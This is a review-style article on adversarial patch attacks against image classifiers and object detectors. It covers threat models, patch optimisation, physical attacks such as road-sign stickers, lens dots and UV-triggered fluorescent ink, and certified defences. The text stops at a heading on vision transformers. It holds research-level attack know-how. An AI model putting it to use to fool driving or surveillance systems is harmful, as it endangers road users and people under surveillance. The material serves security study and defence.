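# Adversarial patches and deployed image-recognition systems: threat models, evidence and defences

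## Image classifiers, adversarial inputs and the aims of trustworthy deep learning

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, such as a printed sticker, whose pattern an attacker has designed to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. The sticker may be on a road sign or a shirt. It reaches the model through the camera, so the attacker never has to touch the computer running the model. Patches are one kind of adversarial example, which is any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. Researchers study them as part of trustworthy deep learning, the study of whether people can rely on deep neural networks that are in use.

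### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a row of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives a grey image one brightness value per pixel, between 0 and 1, and a colour image three, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which typically multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Convolutional networks, long the standard design, build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while newer vision transformers can relate distant parts of the image directly. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) reports that both designs are vulnerable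 to patches.

The last layer yields one score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores z into positive numbers that sum to one, and engineers treat these as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are "stop sign", "speed limit" and "billboard", with scores of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these scores to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the label is the class with the highest value. To change the label, an attacker only has to make another class score higher than "stop sign".

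An object detector locates objects as well as naming them, and it outputs a list of boxes, each with a class. The detector YOLO produces one long vector of values for the whole image and reports nothing when all of them are close to zero. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) designed an attack that altered pictures of stop signs to drive all these values towards zero. A detector can therefore fail in ways a classifier cannot, by missing an object altogether or by reporting one that is not there.

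Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a stop sign and 3.17 if it shows a billboard. The gradient is a list with one entry for each input. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines each entry as the local rate at which the output changes with that input while the others stay fixed. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list efficiently by working backwards through the layers.

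During training, engineers adjust the model's weights in small steps that lower the loss, leaving the images unchanged. An attacker who has a copy of the model can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to raise the loss. These attacks take little effort because they use the same tools as training.

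### The aims of trustworthy deep learning

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe trustworthiness as a set of requirements beyond predictive accuracy. One reason they give is that many different models often reach nearly the same score on a task while relying on different features of the data, so the score is not enough to choose between them.

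Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably under perturbation, whether from noise, a shift in the data or a deliberate attack. Trustworthy deep learning also aims for privacy, fairness and interpretability. Privacy is the protection of sensitive information, including training records that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct from a model. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in outcome between groups of people. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how the model arrives at its output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds uncertainty, which concerns whether a model can "know when it does not know". A model with calibrated confidence meets that aim measurably. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right.

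In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST lists adversarial examples as a security concern, whereas others treat them as a robustness problem. NIST defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. The distinction is useful because a model that performs well in rain and at dusk may still fail against an adversarial sticker. NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

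European law makes a similar division. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity provisions call for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (European Commission, *Article 15*). These duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on which annex of the Act covers the system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Makers must declare the accuracy of their systems, but the article sets no minimum, and accuracy on ordinary images would be very little guide to how well a system resists attacks.

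### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model labels correctly. As a measurement it is perfectly sound. If the test images are a random draw from some source, a score of 99% on 10,000 of them is good evidence that the model will be right about 99% of the time on further random draws from that source. An attacker does not draw at random. Write C(x) for the label that the model gives to image x, y for the correct label, and Δ for the set of changes δ that the attacker is able to make. There are then two error rates to consider:

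- average error: the probability, over random images x, that C(x) ≠ y;
- worst-case error: the probability, over random images x, that C(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ in Δ.

If Δ includes leaving the image unchanged, the worst-case error is at least as large as the average error, but the average error sets no upper limit on it. The worst-case error can be 100% when the average error is 1%, because the attacker needs only one misclassified point within reach of each image. Such points may be so rare under random sampling that no test set of practical size contains any.

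Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that small, designed changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it, and named the altered images adversarial examples. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, and succeeded on every image they tried. On small pictures of handwritten digits, these changes left none of the labels correct, while random noise about sixteen times as large still left 51% correct, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit. Some of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data, so the pockets were not accidents of a single training run.

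### Small changes to every pixel

To say how small a change is, one needs a measure of size, and three are in common use. Carlini and Wagner define them as follows, for a change δ with one entry per pixel value:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|;
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²);
- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by however much.

An image of three grey pixels is enough to show how differently they behave.

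| Image | Pixel values | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pixel a little brighter | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 3 |
| One pixel much brighter | 0.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows the faint change to all three pixels but not the large change to one, while an L0 limit of one pixel allows only the large change. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception exactly. Most early work used L∞ or L2, under which an attack is a faint change across the whole picture, and many authors still include faintness in the definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. Anyone can see a patch, so it needs the wider definition. It is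 closer to an L0 attack, but the altered pixels must lie together.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why a barely visible change to an image can change a classifier's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the attacker changes each value by ε, raising it where its weight is positive and lowering it where its weight is negative. Every change then moves the score in the same direction, for a total shift of εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. If n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, the score shifts by 5.9. That is more than enough to overturn the ranking in the stop-sign example. If the directions are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015 when all the weights have an absolute value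 of 0.01.

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. A simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary test images and 99% after this step, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range. A stronger network, classifying all ten digits, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A model's stated confidence therefore can't be relied on to reveal an attack, even if it is well calibrated on ordinary images.

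Defenders have since narrowed the gap without closing it, mainly through adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images as well as clean ones. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the current standard. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the leaderboard's 30 models for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average they labelled 73.12% of clean images correctly, and 46.69% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The best ordinary model reached 91.0% on clean images, partly because ordinary models often have better architectures. Compared with normally trained models of the same architecture, the robust models were 8.52 points less accurate on clean images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness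 does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under attack for Swin-L, a large transformer that is among the strongest robust models.

Even accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a different attack might succeed where the tested one failed. The standard example is defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed better attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

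Resistance to faint changes also does not carry over to other kinds of input. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust classifiers would disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures designed around a given classifier, its label matched individual choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. These are not everyday error rates, because the pictures were selected to be troublesome, but they are relevant to security because attackers also select their inputs.

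### Through a camera

All of this assumes that the attacker can set the pixel values of the model's input directly. An attacker on a street cannot, because the lens, sensor, distance and light all affect those values. Changing every pixel would also mean covering everything in view, including the sky. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, note that a camera has trouble capturing such changes clearly because they are faint and spread over the whole image.

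Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how well attacks on ImageNet pictures survive being printed and photographed. They printed the attacked pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out the pictures and ran the classifier again. In one experiment they kept only attacks that had succeeded with high confidence before printing. When each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, printing and photographing restored the correct label for 5.1% of the pictures made by a coarse single-step method, and for 87.5% of those made by a finer method that takes many small steps towards an unlikely class. Subtler attacks depend on exact relations between pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. The conditions favoured the attacker, with indoor light, a camera pointed straight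 at the page, and software that squared up each picture afterwards.

Lu and colleagues printed stop signs on office paper and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half. At the shorter distance, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At the longer distance, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. But at that distance the detector also missed most of the clean signs, which makes the result weaker evidence of safety than the paper's title suggests. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

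Patch attacks limit how many pixels the attacker can change, rather than how much each pixel can change. Kurakin and colleagues drew this contrast with contemporary work on printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, in which the attacker could alter only a few pixels but could change them a great deal. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) stopped trying to hide the change. They pointed out that many models run without a person checking each input, and that someone who does notice an odd sticker may take it for art.

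The deployments of concern are those in which a model's output from camera images leads to an action. A car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may drive through a junction. A surveillance system may fail to detect a person. In face recognition, Wei and colleagues distinguish dodging, where the attacker avoids being recognised, from impersonation, where the system mistakes the attacker for somebody else, perhaps the owner of a payment account. They also discuss aerial and satellite image analysis, and robots, which can make the wrong movement when they misidentify what is in front of them.

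## The patch threat model: what the attacker may change and know

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A claim that a classifier resists patches means little without one, because every classifier fails if the patch can cover the whole picture. Researchers largely agree on how to describe the change to the image, but they differ much more over the attacker's aims and knowledge. Two papers with similar success rates may therefore involve attackers of very different strength.

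### The images an attacker can produce

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give the attacker complete control over the pixels in a restricted region and no control over the rest. From an original image x, the attacker can produce any image in the set

A(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z : r ∈ R, z ∈ X }

- X is the set of all possible images of a given size, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.
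- r is a mask as wide and high as the image, with a 0 at each pixel inside the patch and a 1 everywhere else.
- R is the set of masks the attacker may choose from, which fixes the size, shape, number and possible positions of the patches.
- z is any image at all, and supplies the content of the patch.
- ⊙ multiplies two arrays pixel by pixel.

For example, an image might be a row of four grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4), and the patch two pixels wide. The patch fits in three places, so R contains the masks (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). If the attacker picks the middle position and a pattern of one white pixel followed by one black, then r ⊙ x is (0.2, 0, 0, 0.4), (1 − r) ⊙ z is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the attacked image is their sum, (0.2, 1, 0, 0.4). In the worst-case error, A(x) replaces the altered images x + δ.

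An ordinary 224-by-224 test image has 50,176 pixels. A square patch p pixels wide covers p² of them and has (224 − p + 1)² possible positions.

| Side of the square | Pixels covered | Share of the image | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.5% | 43,681 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2.0% | 37,249 |
| 70 | 4,900 | 9.8% | 24,025 |
| 112 | 12,544 | 25% | 12,769 |

A computer can check all 37,249 patch positions, but it cannot check every pattern the patch could carry. A 32-pixel square holds 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible brightness levels, which gives about 10^7,398 patterns. Researchers therefore either search for a harmful pattern, and may miss one, or try to prove that none exists.

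These percentages are of the whole image, so they can understate how much of the object a patch covers. If a square sign is 30 pixels wide in the image, a square patch 22 pixels wide takes up less than 1% of the image but hides more than half of the sign. Once a patch can hide the whole object, the formula still works, but the question no longer makes sense because nobody could say what the correct label is.

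### Why resistance to faint changes is not enough

Under an L∞ limit of 4/255, an attacker may change all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, each by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a 32 × 32 pixel patch may change only 2% of the values, but can set each of them to anything on that scale. Each attacker can produce images that the other cannot, so a guarantee against one does not cover the other.

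*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses an artificial task to show why the two kinds of robustness can conflict. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong input usually equals the label, while many weak inputs are noise with a mean shifted very slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs, each with a shift of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time.

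Lowering every weak input by 0.04 brings the average sum to −200, and the classifier is then right only 2.3% of the time. So small a change would not affect the answer of a classifier that uses only the strong input. A concentrated change has the opposite effect. Changing the strong input alone from +1 to −1 reverses that classifier's answer but moves the sum by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh measured concentrated changes by their L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. They proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, the error it would get by always giving the same answer.

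The theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that resists both patches and faint changes, because photographs are far richer than the inputs in this task and an L1 limit restricts the total change but not its location. In practice, training against faint changes has been an unreliable defence against patches. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, inserted patches digitally into photographs of ten people. With a patch covering 5% of the image, an undefended face recogniser was right 80.7% of the time. Versions trained against L∞ changes were right between 22% and 57% of the time, so the training made them more vulnerable. On traffic signs, the same kind of training usually helped, raising accuracy from 75.9% to 86.9% at best.

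*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) repeats the comparison in both directions on the same ten people. A model trained against faint changes was right 96.1% of the time when each pixel value could change by up to 8 brightness levels, but only 32.8% of the time against a patch covering 10% of the image. A model trained on patches scored 88.1% against the patch and 0% against the faint changes. A third model, trained on patches whose position and pattern a second network kept changing, scored 90.4% against the patch and 94.6% against the faint changes, so one model can resist both attacks, at least on a task this small. The figures depend heavily on the training. Wu and colleagues' models trained against faint changes scored no more than 73.6% against 20-step attacks of the same strength.

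### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label t, C(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder, but the attacker often cares which mistake the model makes. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign will probably still slow down, but it may not if it mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign. *CAAP* (2026) tests both kinds of attack on palmprint recognition, where they correspond to dodging and impersonation.

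Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so Wu and colleagues built their defence around untargeted attacks. The defender then does not have to guess the attacker's purpose. Two errors specific to object detectors give the attacker two further goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there.

### What the attacker knows

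In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model and can compute gradients through it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports that most published patch methods assume this access, which it says real attackers rarely have. *CAAP* assumes it deliberately to measure the worst case, then tests separately whether the patches work on other models. Separating the two tests is sensible because white-box results are useful for judging a defence, since the defender can't be sure what an attacker has found out, but are poor evidence of what an outsider could do to a commercial product.

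A query attack needs only the model's outputs. The method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), for example, uses only a detector's scores. It chooses a position for the patch, makes small random changes to the pattern, and uses the resulting scores to estimate which way to change each pixel. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. Such attacks now need fewer queries. Wei and colleagues describe a method for attacking face recognition that cut the number from thousands to dozens by searching for the position and the pattern together.

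In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker designs the patch on a substitute model, without access to the target, and hopes that it will also work on the target. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) takes this approach to surveillance cameras, designing patches with full knowledge of one person detector and testing them on others. Access can also be mixed. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the attacker can send images to the driving system and read its replies, but designs the patch offline on openly available models.

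Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows their whole defence, including the model's parameters. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) supports this cautious assumption by showing that attacks succeeded against defended models when the attacker treated the defence's image-cleaning step as part of the model. *CAAP*, by contrast, assumes that no special defence is present, so its success rates provide little evidence of how the attack would perform against a protected system.

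### One patch for every scene, or one for each image

With the set A(x), the attacker can look at each image first and design a patch for it. A universal patch has to work on many images that the attacker has not seen, so it needs to be much larger. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing one pixel in a 32 by 32 image, about 0.1% of the area, fooled a classifier on most images. There the attacker knew the model, chose the pixel for each image and accepted any wrong label. Brown and colleagues' own patches had to produce a chosen label on unfamiliar images and at random positions, and needed far more area, especially when the target model was unknown. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, also report that universal patterns are hard to optimise and succeed less often.

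Any printed patch has to be universal to some degree, because the attacker cannot reprint it for each frame. *AdvScene* (2026) describes the common physical setting, in which the attacker optimises the pattern once and attaches it to an object, and the camera then sees it from many distances and angles. Adversarial spectacle frames are an intermediate case, since they only have to work for one wearer's face, but in more than one photograph. Making a universal patch does not always require knowledge of a model. *Sparse-RS* (2020) produced targeted universal patches from queries alone, without a substitute model.

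A defender is safer assuming that the attacker designs a separate patch for each image. An image carrying a universal patch still belongs to A(x), so a proof that covers all of A(x) covers that image too.

### Size, shape and number

A defender has to decide which masks belong to R, usually without having seen the patch. *CertMask* (2025) assumes a rectangle of known size at an unknown position. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) assumes only that the patch is much smaller than the image. Xiang and colleagues ask the defender to estimate the patch's size cautiously, and concede that an estimate that is too low undermines the guarantee.

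The choice of R has a large effect on the results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a proof that no patch within the threat model changes the label. Xiang and colleagues measured it for their defence on 500 ImageNet photographs:

| What the attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% of the image | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
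| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

The attacker controls about the same number of pixels in the first two rows, and again in the last two. Letting the attacker choose the patch's shape allows thousands of different rectangles, including thin strips across the full width of the picture. Adding a second patch multiplies the possible placements. A 22-pixel square, which covers just under 1% of the picture, can go in 41,209 positions, and two such squares can be placed in about 850 million ways.

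An even stronger attacker can change a fixed number of pixels anywhere in the image, adjacent or not, and a patch is a special case of this. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* includes early results against such scattered changes, and also finds that robustness transfers well between patch shapes. This experimental finding about particular models is encouraging for defenders who guess the shape wrongly, but it doesn't extend a proof to shapes outside R.

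### Whether people may notice

The definition of A(x) does not require the patch to look innocent. Wu and colleagues address human suspicion indirectly, by suggesting that people tend to see a few stickers on a stop sign as vandalism but would find a printed poster over the entire sign odd. On this account, suspicion limits the size of a patch, but not necessarily its shape or position.

An attacker can also disguise the pattern. Brown and colleagues limited how far each pixel of the patch could differ from a chosen starting picture, and in another test pulled the patch towards a tie-dye design. The disguised patches kept much of their effect. However, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes a general trade-off in which better disguise weakens the attack, because each constraint on appearance leaves fewer patterns to choose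 from. Since disguise only narrows the choice of patterns, a guarantee that covers every pattern also covers disguised ones.

### What physical attackers control

The physical form of an attack decides how much remains under the attacker's control.

| Physical form | What the attacker must reach | What the attacker chooses | Main limits | Within the model of one small square? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
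| Sticker on or near an object | The object or its surroundings | Pattern, size and position | Printable colours; changing views | Yes for one sticker, but not for several spread apart |
| Eyeglass frames | The wearer's own face | Pattern on the frames | Fixed shape and place; made for one face | No, because the frames stretch across the face |
| Poster over a whole sign | The sign | The sign's entire surface | Looks suspicious | Only when the sign is tiny in the image |
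| Clothing | The wearer's own body | Printed pattern | Cloth bends and the wearer moves | Only if the print is small in the image |
| Sticker on the camera lens | The camera | Colours and positions of a few dots | Blurred and translucent; the same in every image | No, because the dots spread over the image |
| Fluorescent ink | The sign, with a lamp nearby | Pattern, moment and vehicle | Depends on the surrounding light | Yes while lit, if the ink covers a small area |

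The spectacle attack by Wu and colleagues used frames that covered 6.5% of the face image, but a square enclosing them would cover much more. Their stop-sign attack used several small rectangles. Neither attack fits a threat model that allows only one small patch.

A(x) leaves out how a print on clothing changes size and shape in the image as the wearer walks, turns and stands at different distances. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* mentions T-shirts as a practical medium but shows its patches on a flat screen to keep the tests repeatable. *AdvScene* covers only flat, fixed patches, not bending surfaces or changing displays. Such results are therefore only indirect evidence about patches on moving clothing.

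With a sticker on the lens, the attacker never touches the object. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film. So close to the lens, a dot is out of focus and shows up as a faint, blurred spot, which they describe with the formula

new pixel = (1 − α) · old pixel + α · γ

Here γ is the colour of the dot, and α is its opacity at that pixel, highest at the centre and fading outwards. If α is 0.3 and the dot is black, a pixel value of 0.8 becomes 0.56. Li and colleagues photographed 50 printed dots to find out which spots a real lens produces. They used the results to fix the radius, opacity and fading, so the attacker could choose only where to place up to ten dots and which of ten colours to give each one.

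The same dots appear in every picture the camera takes, so the pattern had to work on every view of a given kind of object. In video tests on five pairs of classes, it produced the chosen wrong label about half the time and cut the classifier's accuracy to 27%. A(x) allows any content within the patch, so translucency alone would not put this attack outside it. The attack is difficult to defend against because the spots are large and scattered, and no small square contains them all.

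With fluorescent ink, an attacker can choose when the attack happens. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) apply transparent ink to a traffic sign, where it stays invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. The attacker can wait for a particular hour or car, and other drivers see an apparently normal sign. The attacker needs access to the sign but not to the vehicle, and doesn't need to know the model's internals. Yuan and colleagues put the cost below $100, compared with $1,500 or more for the projector used in an earlier light-based attack.

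In low light, the ink made systems misread signs or report false ones in at least 98.31% of attempts, and miss real signs in at least 87.81%, though Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that surrounding light, distance and speed all affect the glow. A(x) describes single images and does not represent a trigger. A proof for a small patch would still cover a frame in which the ink is glowing, as long as the ink stays within the permitted region, but a tester who inspected the sign with the lamp off would find nothing wrong.

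### Why one square patch became the standard

Most work on provable defences assumes one square patch of limited size, placed anywhere in the image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses this assumption by default. Xiang and colleagues call the setting a popular open research question, and say they chose it partly to compare their results with earlier ones. It is also convenient, because a single number, the side of the square, describes the attacker, and there are few enough positions for a defence to cover them all.

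Wu and colleagues justify a similar model, with a rectangle in place of the square. They argue that spectacle frames and stop-sign stickers both cover part of what the camera sees, and that attackers keep this part small to avoid suspicion. They admit that real attacks need not be rectangular or have a fixed size, and that a physical attacker usually can't put a patch anywhere they like.

The standard attacker is stronger than a real one in several respects. This attacker can place a patch in the middle of the sky, aim it at the exact pixel where the model is weakest, and set every colour value without loss from printing, distance or glare. Someone who takes over an advertising panel at a bus stop, as in the study of driving systems, is limited to the panel's location. The threat model also includes any patch that fits inside the square, so a proof for a 32-pixel square covers a round sticker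 32 pixels across.

In other respects the standard attacker is weaker. The model doesn't cover attacks that use several stickers spread over one sign, spectacle frames, large prints on clothing, posters over whole signs or dots on a lens. It also doesn't cover a single sticker once the camera is close enough that the sticker appears larger than the allowed square. These squares are usually small. Proofs on ImageNet commonly assume a square covering 1 to 3% of the image, less than half the share that the spectacle frames took up. Leaving out whole-sign posters may matter least, since an attacker who can cover a sign could remove it instead.

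## How a patch changes a classifier's answer, on screen and in print

A printed patch has to work in many scenes, so Brown and colleagues looked for the single pattern that does best on average. Write ŷ for the label the attacker wants, such as "toaster", and A(p, x, l, t) for the image that results from applying a transformation t to the patch p and pasting it into image x at position l. The patch they sought is

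p̂ = arg max_p E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Pr is the probability the classifier assigns to the label, E is the average over random images, positions and transformations, and arg max gives the pattern that makes this average highest.

Each average reduces what the attacker needs to know. Averaging over images rules out patterns that work only against one particular background. Averaging over positions means the attacker doesn't have to place the patch at an exact point. Averaging over transformations, here rotations and changes of size, helps the pattern keep working when the camera moves. Brown and colleagues took this last technique, called expectation over transformation, from Athalye and colleagues, who had 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

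The logarithm also penalises failures heavily. Suppose one pattern gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 in three scenes and 0.001 in a fourth, while another gives it 0.6 in all four. The first has the higher average probability, 0.74 against 0.6, but its average logarithm is lower, −1.73 against −0.51. The second pattern therefore scores higher on the objective, and it makes "toaster" the top label in every scene.

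A pattern that has to work in many scenes is weaker in any one of them, so a striking result on one image is weak evidence of how well a printed patch will work. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss of strength on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of the image as a whole. They placed a two-metre decal on vehicle roofs in computer-generated aerial views, and counted an attack as successful when the model's outline of the vehicle no longer overlapped enough with the true one. When they fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 views, all 24 attacks succeeded, and the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single pattern optimised over 855 other views succeeded on 58% of the same 24, and removed only 6.5% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal.

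### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 test images and counted how often the classifier gave the target label. They optimised some patches for all five models together and some for a single model. They also optimised a patch for four models and tested it on the fifth, which stood in for an unknown target. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, did much worse than the optimised patches, so the effect does not come simply from showing the classifier a toaster.

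In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five models for which they had optimised the sticker. The patch also had some effect on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggested that the effect was limited because they had not restricted the patch to printable colours. It is at least as likely that the effect was limited because they had not optimised the patch for the app's model, since the sticker that fooled VGG16 also came from an ordinary colour printer.

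A larger test, carried out entirely on screen, points the same way. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, optimised ten patches, each for a different target label, on three older networks. They pasted each patch, which covered 5% of the picture, into 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ran 127 models on the results. These eight are typical:

| Model | Used to design the patches? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Gave the target label |
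|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| A model trained on far more images | No | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

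On the twelve unseen models that Pintor and colleagues examined in detail, the patches produced the chosen label only 0.3 to 10.6% of the time, but accuracy still fell by 6 to 38 percentage points. Some of that fall must come from the patch covering part of the object, which any sticker would do. In a black-box transfer attack, then, the attacker tends to lose control over which mistake the model makes before losing the ability to cause one. The chosen label often rose in the ranking without reaching the top. GoogLeNet placed it among its five most likely labels for 32.6% of the images.

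### Why a small area can outweigh the rest

Brown and colleagues explain their result by salience. An ImageNet photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier learns to label the item that stands out most. On this account, a patch works because it stands out to the network more than any real object.

Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Many convolutional networks, ResNet-50 among them, reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. In effect, the network gives each of the 49 cells a score for every class and then averages the scores. Suppose that the true class leads a certain false class by 2 in every cell, and that the attacker then covers four cells with a patch. The other 45 cells still favour the true class by 2 each, or 90 in total. The false class wins if each of the four patched cells favours it by more than 22.5.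 If each favours it by 30, the average lead of the true class is

(45 × 2 − 4 × 30) / 49 = −0.61

and the classifier gives the wrong label, although 92% of the cells still point to the right one.

A cell can reach 30 because the layers before the averaging usually set no upper limit on a feature, and the averaging doesn't impose one. Ordinary photographs may never produce such a value, but the attacker searches for patterns that do. If the network capped the evidence from any cell at 5, the four patched cells could contribute at most 20 against 90, and the patch would fail. The attacker would then have to control at least 15 of the 49 cells. Some provable defences use this idea of capping the evidence from each cell.

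The example assumes that a patch over four cells affects only those four, which makes the network look more robust than it is. In a deep network, a feature's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is usually much larger than the 32-pixel square that corresponds to one cell. A patch can therefore alter the evidence in cells it does not cover.

An attack that hides an object can also work by removing evidence for the true class. Shrestha and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that support a given class. Their decal lowered the support for "vehicle" in the area it covered, but that support did not shift onto the decal, which held only 0 to 6% of the total. Salience therefore explains the toaster sticker, which has to make a false class win, better than it explains an attack that only has to weaken the true class.

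### Patches against vision transformers

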